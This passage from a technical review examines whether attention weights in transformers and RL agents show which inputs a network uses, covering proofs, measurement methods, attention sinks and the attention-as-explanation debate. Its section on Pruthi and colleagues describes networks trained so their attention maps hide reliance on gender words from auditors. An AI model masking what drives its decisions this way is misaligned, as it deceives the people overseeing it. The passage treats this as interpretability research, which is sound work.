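Among these proofs, the one in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closest to training an agent from scratch. The agent explores a hidden tree in which every internal node has k children and one leaf is the goal. At each step it sees the current node's name and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move to the parent or to any of the k children. An illegal move, such as trying the same child twice, ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward.

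The transformer has two attention heads, which range over the agent's past steps:

- The first compares the current node with the nodes where the agent took its earlier actions. After training it retrieves the actions already taken at the current node, and the readout matrix P makes those less probable. At a node where the agent hasn't acted before, the head attends to a filler entry at the start of the history.
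- The second looks at the labels of the nodes. Through another readout matrix, Q, it makes moving up more probable at a wrong leaf and less probable at an internal node.

Each head has one merged query-key matrix. Both attention matrices and both readouts start at zero, so the agent begins with uniform attention and picks actions at random. As in the worked example of the previous section, the attention matrices get no gradient until the readouts have moved. Unlike in that example, even a random agent often succeeds at this task. With k = 3 and a tree of depth 1, it finds the goal about 28 per cent of the time.

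Yang and colleagues prove that training on trees of depth 1 brings the success rate on those trees arbitrarily close to 1, and that by then both attention matrices and Q have nearly their final form. But on a tree of depth l the success rate is still only of order 1/k^(l−1), because the agent usually fails to move back up after trying every child of a node below the root. In the second stage they freeze everything except P and train on trees of depth 2. The agent then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on trees of any depth up to a chosen limit. The attention thus becomes selective entirely during training on depth-1 trees, and in the second stage the agent learns how strongly to act on what the first head retrieves.

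The proof uses exact gradients, but Yang and colleagues' experiments used sampled batches of 256 episodes. With k = 3, they trained for 1,000 updates at depth 1 and 49,600 at depth 2. To speed up training, they also kept updating the first head's attention in the second stage. The matrices approached the predicted patterns, and the agents searched trees deeper than those they had trained on.

Even a fully trained head can have moderately high attention entropy in this task. If the agent has tried three children of the current node, all three actions are relevant, and the first head divides its weight among them.

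### Comparing three ways of training the same network

The proofs don't establish whether a policy gradient leads to different attention patterns from other methods. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, policy gradients and Q-learning, which trains the network's outputs to predict future reward. The network was a one-layer, one-head transformer, and the task was to find a path between two nodes of a directed graph with 100 nodes.

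Wang and colleagues tracked the attention maps during training with each of the three methods. They report that the trained network's output always depended mainly on the target node and the current node, the two inputs that matter for choosing the next step. This is weak evidence about whether policy gradients can create selective attention, because both reinforcement-learning methods started from a network that supervised training had already shaped. Part of the Q-learning analysis also assumes selectivity, since it fixes attention entirely on the target node.

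Their theorems concern the network's outputs. With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the supervised loss on the valid paths the network has just generated. This also explains the flat-gradient problem, because a network that never generates a valid path has no examples to learn from.

They also prove that policy-gradient training without a penalty for drifting from the original model tends to make the network's choice among valid steps less varied, even after it reaches 100 per cent accuracy. In their experiments, the network ended up with one path for each pair of nodes. Q-learning kept more variety when it also received rewards for individual steps, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when it received a reward only for the whole path. These results describe the entropy of the network's actions rather than of its attention.

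### What do the positive results have in common?

The positive results all depend on early successes that reveal which inputs were useful. Learning depends on how much more often the network succeeds when it selects correctly, so a high reward rate alone isn't enough. In the parity task, the untrained network is right about half the time but learns almost nothing from each reward. Short problems, partial solutions and shallow trees all increase this difference in success rate, but learning them helps with hard problems only if both use the same lookup.

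The inputs are also easy to tell apart. The position labels in the first and third tasks and the node names in the search task have orthogonal embeddings, and each edge of the chains has its own token. The attention scores can therefore pick out any one input without affecting the rest. Noci and colleagues' analysis of correlated inputs suggests that the same reward would produce a weaker gradient if the inputs were similar.

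Finally, the tasks can't be solved reliably from an equal-weight average. An average of three transitions, for example, doesn't record which comes first. Where an average is enough, as it nearly was in Iqbal and Sha's Cooperative Navigation, these theorems give no reason to expect selective attention.

These conditions are sufficient for particular small networks, and nobody has shown that they are necessary in general. So even if an agent with diffuse attention fails to meet one of them, its attention may be diffuse for some other reason.

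### Would the same happen in a PPO agent trained from scratch?

The proofs leave out several difficulties that such an agent faces. They use exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, and this noise matters most where the gradient is nearly zero. An exact gradient of 10⁻²⁰ still points in the right direction, and Adam could in principle enlarge it, but noise would hide a gradient that small if it were estimated from samples. The barrier for long tasks is therefore likely to be worse in practice than the theorem suggests. The positive results are more robust to noise, since Huang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both reproduced them with batches of a few hundred episodes, though only on small tasks.

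Merging the query and key matrices also makes learning easier, because it avoids the saddle point that arises when separate matrices both start near zero. A merged matrix can represent the same scores, but the training times in these proofs don't apply to ordinary attention layers, which use separate matrices.

The pretrained parts are probably the largest difference between these settings and a PPO agent trained from scratch. Huang et al. and Bu et al. give the network a feed-forward part that already performs each step correctly once attention selects the right input. Ran-Milo et al. fix the value matrix and assume an initial preference for moving forwards. A PPO agent trained from scratch has to learn what to do with an input while it is still learning which input to use. Only the search agent of Yang et al. learns both from scratch, and it relies on a task where random actions often succeed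 and on a schedule that freezes most of the network at the right moment.

None of the proofs covers PPO's clipping, its repeated updates on each batch, or a critic. A critic could make the long-task problem easier, because with accurate value estimates the agent can learn from a good step immediately, without getting every later step right. But the critic has to learn which states are promising from the same sparse rewards, and at the start of training it may be no better than the policy at identifying them. Rewards along the way, which many control tasks give, can also make the problem easier.

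## What does diffuse attention say about which inputs are used?

Even when training leaves attention diffuse, the network's output may depend heavily on some inputs and not at all on others. Someone who finds near-uniform weights in a network might draw any of these conclusions:

- The head does not select. It gives every input about the same share of the average.
- The network treats its inputs alike, so no input affects the output more than any other.
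- The network ignores a particular input, so its output would be the same whatever that input contained.

Near-uniform weights are evidence only that the head does not select among its inputs. They can't show that all inputs have equal effects, because an input's effect also depends on its value vector and on what later layers do with it. They also aren't evidence that an input goes unused, since under uniform attention every value vector enters the average with a weight of 1/n.

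### Equal weights with unequal effects

Suppose that the later layers read the attention output along one direction r, so that the decision depends only on r·o. Since o = Σ a_i v_i,

r·o = Σ a_i (r·v_i).

Each input contributes its attention weight times the projection of its value vector on the readout direction. If two inputs both have a weight of 0.5 and their projections are 4 and 0, they contribute 2 and 0. The projection can also be negative, in which case the input counts against the decision. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show this. (In a deep network there is no single fixed r, but for small changes the gradient of the output with respect to o plays the same role.)

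Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked this out for a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear readout. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of word t is

a_t W_Vᵀ r + (a_t/√d) · r·(v_t − o) · W_Kᵀ q.

The first term is the word's effect through its value vector. The second arises because changing the word also changes its attention score. If attention is uniform because W_Kᵀ q is zero, the second term vanishes and the first is the same for every word. The classifier is then equally sensitive to all its words, but they still contribute different amounts, because r·v_t depends on the word. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) call these two quantities sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output, and saliency, which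 is how much the actual input contributed.

An input's measured effect also depends on how one removes it. In the example with projections of 4 and 0, setting the second value vector to zero leaves the output at 2. Masking the second input instead raises the output to 4, because the first input then gets all the weight. The second input adds nothing to the output directly, but it halves the first input's contribution by taking half the weight.

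### How the encoder can do the selecting

Earlier layers may transform an input x_i a great deal before it reaches the attention layer as a value vector φ(x_i). With uniform weights, the attention output is the mean of these vectors, and φ can map irrelevant inputs to zero.

For example, suppose a driving agent observes ten other vehicles, and φ is 20 minus a vehicle's distance in metres, or zero if the vehicle is more than 20 metres away. If one vehicle is 5 metres away and the rest are more than 20 metres away, the mean is 15/10 = 1.5. Moving the near vehicle by one metre changes this output, but moving another from 60 metres to 80 does not. All ten attention weights are 0.1, but the output depends on the exact distance of only one vehicle.

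Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Deep Sets*. If the elements of a set come from a countable collection, every function of the set that doesn't depend on their order can be written as ρ(Σ φ(x)) for some functions ρ and φ. In one of their experiments, a network learned to add up handwritten digits from images. Every image had the same weight in the sum, so any difference between what a 9 and a 0 contributed had to come from φ.

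Equal weights can be enough to pick out a single input. The larger of two numbers is their mean plus their standard deviation, so if φ(x) = (x, x²), the later layers can compute the maximum from an unweighted average. But exact selection among more inputs requires more dimensions. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) point out that the countable version of the theorem can require a φ too discontinuous for any neural network to represent. They proved that if φ and ρ are continuous, n dimensions are enough to represent every continuous order-independent function of n real numbers, but fewer than n can't represent even the maximum.

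This limit applies to exact representation, and approximations can need far fewer dimensions. Averaging exp(βx), taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the maximum to within (ln n)/β using one dimension. With ten inputs and β = 10, the error is at most 0.23.

Selecting in the encoder has some disadvantages compared with selecting by attention:

- The average dilutes the signal by 1/n. The near vehicle's 15 becomes 1.5 with ten inputs and 0.054 with 280. Later layers can scale this up again, but they also scale up whatever the irrelevant inputs left behind. If each irrelevant input leaves a random remainder with a standard deviation of 1, the signal is 5 times the size of the combined remainder with ten inputs, and only 0.9 times with 280.
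- The encoder processes each input separately, so it can select only by what that input contains. This is enough if each vehicle's position is relative to the agent. In Iqbal and Sha's rover game, however, the value vector of a tower is the same whichever rover the critic is evaluating, which may be part of the reason why their uniform-attention control did poorly there.
- Attention computes a mean, while the theorem is about sums. For a fixed number of inputs the difference is only a factor of n, but when the number varies, the mean loses the count. One pedestrian and three identical pedestrians give the same mean.

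Training can find solutions of this kind. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2023 study of how transformers learn topics from text, in which a network with uniform attention reached a nearly optimal loss because its other parts compensated. The railway pricing agents may be an example from reinforcement learning, since their final revenue hardly depended on their attention weights.

### Information that doesn't depend on this head's weights

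An input can also have its own effect on the decision through parts of the network other than the encoder. Even if a self-attention layer adds the same average to every position, the residual path preserves the differences between positions, so a later layer can still select among them. Other heads in the same layer may also be selective.

In deeper layers, it isn't clear which input an attention weight refers to. Bastings and Filippova note that attention weights describe one point in the computation, when each representation may already contain information from several inputs. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that each position's own token contributed most to its representation in the first three layers, and that attention mixed the tokens strongly from about the third layer on. A token could often still be identified from its representation even when the other tokens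 together had contributed more to it.

A network with diffuse attention can still distinguish its inputs well. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the network has to rely on "key" rather than "cabinets". It was right 96 per cent of the time, although its attention was almost uniform above the third layer in the sentences they plotted.

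Abnar and Zuidema measured how much each word mattered by replacing the words one at a time with an "unknown" marker and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last. They suggest that the representations in the higher layers may all carry similar information. If so, it matters little which position the last layer attends to, and diffuse attention there doesn't mean the words had equal effects. However, they averaged the weights over all eight heads, so some heads may have been more selective than the plots show.

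### What near-uniform weights do establish

Near-uniform weights limit how far the attention output can be from the plain mean v̄. Suppose that all the value vectors lie in a ball with centre c and radius R. Because the attention weights and the uniform weights both sum to 1,

o − v̄ = Σ (a_i − 1/n)(v_i − c),

and the length of this vector is at most R·Σ|a_i − 1/n|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds the sum by √(2(ln n − H)), where H is the entropy of the weights. Therefore

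‖o − v̄‖ ≤ 2R√((ln n − H)/2).

At a normalised entropy of 0.99, the output is within about 0.21R of the plain mean for ten inputs, and within 0.34R for 280. This entropy bound is rather loose. If one of ten inputs has a score of 1 and the others have 0, it gives 0.38R, while the bound R·Σ|a_i − 1/n| gives 0.26R. Someone with access to the value vectors can compute the difference from the mean, o − v̄, directly.

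A deviation can be small compared with R but large compared with the variation in the mean. If 280 inputs have values of +1 or −1 at random, R is 1 and their mean is typically about 0.06 from zero. Attention with a normalised entropy of 0.99 could move the output by several times that amount.

Later layers can also amplify the deviation. For small scores,

o ≈ v̄ + (1/n) Σ δ_i v_i,

where δ_i is the difference between input i's score and the average score. If a second head uses the same value vectors and is exactly uniform, the next layer can subtract its output and keep only the part that depends on δ_i. Multiplying this part by 20 turns a deviation of 0.2 into 4, which is enough to shift the relative odds of two actions by a factor of about 55. So a network could in principle select quite sharply using two heads that both look diffuse.

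Fixing the weights at 1/n can show whether a trained network does this, but the bound can't. The bound also doesn't limit how much v̄ itself depends on a particular input, because the encoder determines that.

### Adding the value vectors to the measurement

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, ‖a_i f(x_i)‖, where f(x_i) is the value vector after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. The length of f(x) typically varied by about 22 per cent around its mean, but in the head with the most variation it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two inputs with equal weights in that head could differ in contribution by a factor of 13.

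They also found that BERT discounts very common words through the value vectors instead of the attention weights. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Judged by attention weights alone, BERT would seem to treat common and rare words alike.

Length still isn't the same as effect, because it leaves out direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply each attention weight by the relative length of its transformed value vector and by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the layer's output. The results sum to 1 and can be negative. In four language models, they removed tokens by setting their value vectors to zero, and their measure predicted the damage to the model's predictions better than weights or norms did. Raw attention weights did worst, and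 adding direction brought the largest improvement. (The main comparison left out attention sinks, the tokens that receive very large weights despite carrying little information.)

But the direction of the layer's output need not be the direction that later layers use. To see this, extend the earlier example so that the two value vectors are (10, 4) and (10, 0), and the decision depends only on the second coordinate:

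| Measure | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted norm | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Contribution weight | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Contribution to the decision | 2 | 0 |

All three measures that stop at the attention layer give the inputs nearly equal scores, because both vectors have a large component that doesn't affect the decision.

### Following attention through several layers

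Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout to trace attention weights back to the original inputs. It replaces each layer's attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the residual path, and multiplies these matrices together from the first layer up. In the verb task, the last layer's rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of replacing each word, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights. This is plausibly because multiplying by nearly uniform upper layers averages the lower layers' patterns but preserves any preference those patterns share.

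Rollout is only informative if at least one layer attends unevenly. If all L layers are exactly uniform, rollout gives each position's own input a share of 2^(−L) + (1 − 2^(−L))/n and divides the rest equally among the other inputs. With ten inputs and six layers, that is 0.114 for its own input and 0.098 for each of the others. These shares are the same whatever the value vectors contain, so rollout can't detect selection by the encoder.

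Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual path. A follow-up from Kobayashi's group, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), instead estimated the split from the lengths of the vectors. Rollout's advantage over raw attention may not carry over to other networks. In a sentiment classifier, the last layer's rollout had a correlation of only 0.13 with the input gradients, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

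Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that the method omits the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward layers. In networks that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, they found that the rows of the rollout matrix became more alike with depth. Every position then appears to draw on the inputs in the same proportions, though it may draw on some inputs more than others. Biccari and colleagues warn that similar rows are not in themselves evidence that the network has learned anything.

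The rows of an attention matrix can be similar without the weights being uniform. *When Attention Collapses* (Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) found that many deeper layers of the GPT-2 language models have attention matrices close to rank one, meaning that all the rows are nearly proportional. The paper describes this as near-uniform averaging, but it probably isn't. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so uniform weights differ from row to row: 1 for the first token, ½ and ½ for the second, and so on.

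Sanyal and colleagues define the rank of an attention matrix as the number of components needed to account for 90 per cent of the squared singular values. For exactly uniform attention over their 100 tokens, one component accounts for at most 77 per cent, so the rank would be at least 2. If every token instead puts all its weight on the first token, the rank is exactly 1. In the last four layers of a small GPT-2, the average rank was 1.2, even though they counted only the highest-ranked head in each layer. These layers are therefore more likely to concentrate attention on the same few tokens than to spread it evenly.

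### When a large weight carries little content

Such concentration is common in language models. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads in widely used models. This token is usually just a marker for the start of the text.

A large weight has little effect if the value vector is short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality, by which the output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while nine other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally and have value vectors of length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the other nine together can contribute one of length up to 0.10. The normalised entropy is 0.24, which looks selective, although the head weights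 the nine content tokens equally. Removing the sink and rescaling the other weights before computing the entropy would show this.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Its separator token tends to receive large weights, but its transformed vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that normalisation turns sinks into nearly constant vectors, so they also carry little information about the particular text.

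A constant vector can still affect the output. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled down the first token's value vector in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that this vector points slightly against the other tokens' value vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, and suggest that it cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also finds that sinks have short value vectors opposed to the content. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink as a bias that the layer adds to every token's output.

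Some sinks strongly affect the output or carry information. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the attention output at many positions, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that sinks encode structured, global information. It also describes sinks on uninformative image patches in models that process both images and text. These findings come from pretrained models, so it isn't clear how common sinks are in agents trained from scratch. If an agent's attention map has a bright spot on an empty part of the screen, the value vector there needs checking before anyone concludes that the agent relies on what is there.

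## What did experiments on attention as explanation find?

Attention weights can differ from the effects of the inputs, and from 2019 on, researchers in language processing argued about how much they differ in trained networks. Most of their experiments used the same kind of supervised text classifier. In this classifier, a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, turns each word into a vector. A single attention head averages these vectors, and a linear layer turns the average into a prediction. Because the BiLSTM passes information along the text, the vector at one word's position can contain information about any other word.

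The researchers also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. A faithful explanation matches what the network computed, while a plausible one makes sense to a person. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a negative film review is plausible, but it is faithful only if the prediction depended on that word.

### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the output when the word is removed. For each text, they ranked the words by each measure and computed Kendall's τ between the attention ranking and each of the other two. τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties,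 a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings order 70 per cent of word pairs the same way.

They also trained classifiers with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Here are the mean correlations with attention, with one value for each class where there are two classes:

| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | Word-by-word encoder, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
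| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The agreement is weak for the BiLSTM and much stronger for the word-by-word encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder is the cause, because a heat map shows each weight on a single word, but the weight applies to a vector that may reflect the whole text.

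Attention weights agree better with gradients for the word-by-word encoder partly because, when the attention weights are held fixed, each word's gradient in that encoder contains its attention weight as a factor. But this can't be the whole reason, because agreement with leave-one-out importance, which doesn't hold the weights fixed, was also about 0.375 higher for that encoder.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking these arbitrarily could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance. That correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out importance. They leave open whether attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words.

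*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a more basic objection from Neely and colleagues, that using agreement as a test assumes one of the measures is nearly ideal. They found little correlation among a range of such measures. A low τ therefore shows that at least one of the two rankings is a poor guide, but not which one.

Another weakness of τ is that it depends only on the order of the weights, so it counts a difference between 0.101 and 0.100 as much as one between 0.9 and 0.1. A near-uniform head could score well or badly because of differences that hardly affect its output.

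### How many inputs must be removed to change the decision?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, regardless of how the encoder had already transformed the words. In trained classifiers with five or ten classes, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed.

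Some of the models attend to whole sentences in the last layer. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision in only 9 to 14 per cent of documents, although most documents had fairly few sentences. Removing a randomly chosen sentence changed it even less often. Removing the top sentence also nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one did, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

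They then removed inputs one after another until the decision changed, ordering them by attention weight in one ranking and by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight in another. In every model with an encoder, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In 14 of the 24 models, however, removing only the top input in the gradient ranking changed the decision less often than removing only the input with the largest attention weight, so the gradient ranking's advantage came from documents that required several removals.

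Many documents required a great many removals, and for several combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median was at or near 100 per cent of the inputs. Even a good ranking can require many removals. If a classifier averages 100 words with equal weights, and 60 count +1 and 40 count −1, the best order still has to remove 21 words before the decision changes. Serrano and Smith similarly suggest that removing the top sentence rarely changed the decision because several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic. They compare rankings with one another because finding the smallest set of inputs whose removal changes the decision would mean testing far too many combinations.

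Decisions changed after far fewer words were removed in models whose encoder combined only neighbouring words than in models with recurrent encoders. They changed sooner still in models with no encoder, where ranking words by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. In one such model, trained on Amazon reviews, every ranking, including a random one, required removing more than half the words in at most 12.4 per cent of documents. Two separate studies therefore found that attention weights are a fair guide to the inputs a model uses when each input keeps its own information, but a poor one when a recurrent encoder has mixed information across inputs.

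### Can different weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, then attending to other words should change the prediction. They first shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, without changing the rest of the network, and recorded the median change in output. The median change was often small, even when one word had originally held a large weight. For one negative review that the classifier scored 0.01, it was 0.006.

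This test is uninformative for a head with uniform weights, because shuffling equal weights leaves them unchanged. The output would stay the same even if the decision depended entirely on one input's value vector.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the adversarial ones favoured "was", but the prediction was practically the same. Positive diabetes cases were an exception, probably because a few words in the record are enough to identify the disease.

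Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that this search had too much freedom. It set the weights for each text independently, although in the network one trained layer computes them for all texts. An average IMDb review has 179 words. Requiring its weights to sum to 1 and the output to stay the same leaves 177 directions in which the weights can move, so it would be surprising if no alternative existed. Jain and Wallace themselves note that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

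Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial networks to match the original network's predictions while moving their attention away from the original weights. A coefficient in the loss set the balance between these two goals. They also trained networks with attention weights fixed at 1/n. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 for a perfect classifier. The mean divergence from the original attention weights is in brackets.

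| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Adversarial network, moderate distance | Adversarial network, greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.643 (0.69) |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.872 (0.69) |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.885 (0.69) |
| SST (single sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.811 (0.65) |
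| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested |

Attention weights could change a lot without reducing performance, which supports Jain and Wallace. But on three of the datasets, changing them as much as possible did reduce performance, and on the diabetes and anaemia data the attention furthest from the original did worse than no selection at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, though much less so than the text-by-text search suggested.

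An adversarial network has its own encoder, so its attention may faithfully reflect its own computation. Finding such a network shows that the same predictions are compatible with different attention maps, but not that the original network's map was wrong.

Retraining the original network from eight random seeds gave a baseline for how much attention varies without an adversary. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely for negative diabetes cases, so a large distance between two sets of weights is less remarkable on those cases than it looks. This variation also means that an attention map from one training run may reflect that run rather than the task.

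### Why some datasets can't settle the question

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets because uniform weights did about as well as learned ones there, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." On such a task, training does little to favor one set of weights over another. If changing the weights then leaves the predictions the same, this shows that the task can be done without selecting among inputs, but not whether attention is a good explanation in networks that do need to select.

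As with the multi-agent controls, a good result with uniform weights shows that the task can be done well without learned attention weights, though a particular network may still rely on them. The excluded datasets are therefore poor evidence for a general claim about attention, but Jain and Wallace's warning still applies to anyone who uses attention maps on tasks like these.

Bastings and Filippova relay a similar criticism from Vashishth and colleagues, who asked why the debate concentrated on classifying single texts, where attention matters least. In translation, uniform weights are much more harmful. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, measured the difference with recurrent networks that read one sequence and write another:

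| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence (% correct) | 99.9 | 93.8 | 84.1 |
| Reversing a sequence (% correct) | 100.0 | 88.1 | 84.1 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 24.4 | 18.5 | 14.9 |

In the copying task, each output token depends on exactly one input token. Uniform attention gave that token an average weight of only 5.2 per cent, but the network still produced 93.8 per cent of the tokens correctly. Attention can therefore be diffuse even when the output depends almost entirely on one input, because the recurrent encoder and decoder could carry the information about that input without attention favouring it.

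### Do the learned weights contain useful information?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether one network's attention weights could help another. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and averages the results, using uniform weights, weights it learned itself, or weights taken from another network. On the diabetes data, its F1 was 0.40 with uniform weights, 0.70 with its own weights, and 0.75 with the BiLSTM's. On IMDb, the corresponding scores were 0.86, 0.89 and 0.91. The adversarial networks' weights gave much lower scores, 0.50 on diabetes and 0.70 on IMDb, but did as well as the BiLSTM's on anaemia.

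This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't set the weights arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The BiLSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so it could in principle put weight on favourable words when the review is favourable and on hostile words when it is hostile. The simple network would then do better because the weights carry information about the BiLSTM's prediction. The test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, and useful weights need not show what the BiLSTM relied on.

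### Weights trained to mislead

The adversarial networks only had to have different attention, but Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to hide their use of particular words. They added −λ ln(1 − m) to the loss, where m is the total attention weight on those words. The penalty is 0.69λ when the words get half the attention and 4.6λ when they get 99 per cent, so the network can lower its loss by attending elsewhere, as long as it can still use the words.

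One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. The researchers had selected the data so that gender was a strong clue. A BiLSTM classifier reached 93.3 per cent accuracy with gender words removed and 96.4 per cent with them included. In the second case, these words received half of its attention. After training with the penalty, they received less than 0.01 per cent, and accuracy was 96.7 per cent.

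In a second task, pronouns alone determined the correct label, and this made it possible to see how the networks got around the penalty:

- The BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still classified over 99 per cent of texts correctly.
- A simpler network that attends directly to word vectors could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns. Their share of the attention had dropped from 99.2 to 0.8 per cent, so a pronoun vector would have to be about 124 times as long to contribute as much as before.

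The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. In a sentiment task where the words it applied to made up nearly half the text, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 61.0 per cent. BERT, a much larger network, kept its accuracy above 90 per cent while its attention to those words fell to almost nothing.

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heat maps from the occupation classifiers and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66 per cent of predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions. The original maps scored 3.00, the manipulated maps 2.67, and maps from the adversarial method of Wiegreffe and Pinter, which tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word, 1.00. Three people are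 a very small sample, but the experiment clearly separates plausibility from faithfulness, because the manipulated maps were plausible but unfaithful.

The experiment shows that a low attention weight can't rule out a strong influence. This matters most when the person who trained the network wants to hide such an influence from an auditor. Ordinary training doesn't include the experiment's penalty, so the results don't measure how often strong influences get low weights by accident.

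### "An" explanation or "the" explanation?

Much of the disagreement between the first papers is about whether a faithful explanation must be unique. Jain and Wallace expected it to be more or less unique, so if two very different sets of attention weights give the same prediction, that counts against both as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides an explanation, which needn't be the only one.

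Suppose a review contains "brilliant" and "moving", and either word would be enough for a positive prediction. Attention to either word gives a sufficient reason, and that reason remains true even if the weights could be swapped. Jain and Wallace allow for this case, but maintain that an explanation should then highlight both words. This defence of attention doesn't help when the alternative weights fall on a word like "was", unless the encoder had moved some of the relevant information there.

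Which standard to apply depends on the purpose. Bastings and Filippova note that most of these papers had a model developer in mind, who wants to know which inputs the network used and has little need for a convincing explanation. For a developer, a sufficient reason is useful but incomplete. If "moving" would have produced the same prediction, a developer who removes the influence of "brilliant" will be surprised that the prediction stays the same. A plausible highlight may be enough for a reader who only wants to find the relevant passage in a long document quickly. Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

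### The case for saliency methods

If the aim is to find out which inputs mattered, Bastings and Filippova argue, there is no reason to use attention weights, because saliency methods address that question directly. These methods follow the whole path from the input to the output, including the encoder and the layers above attention. The main types are:

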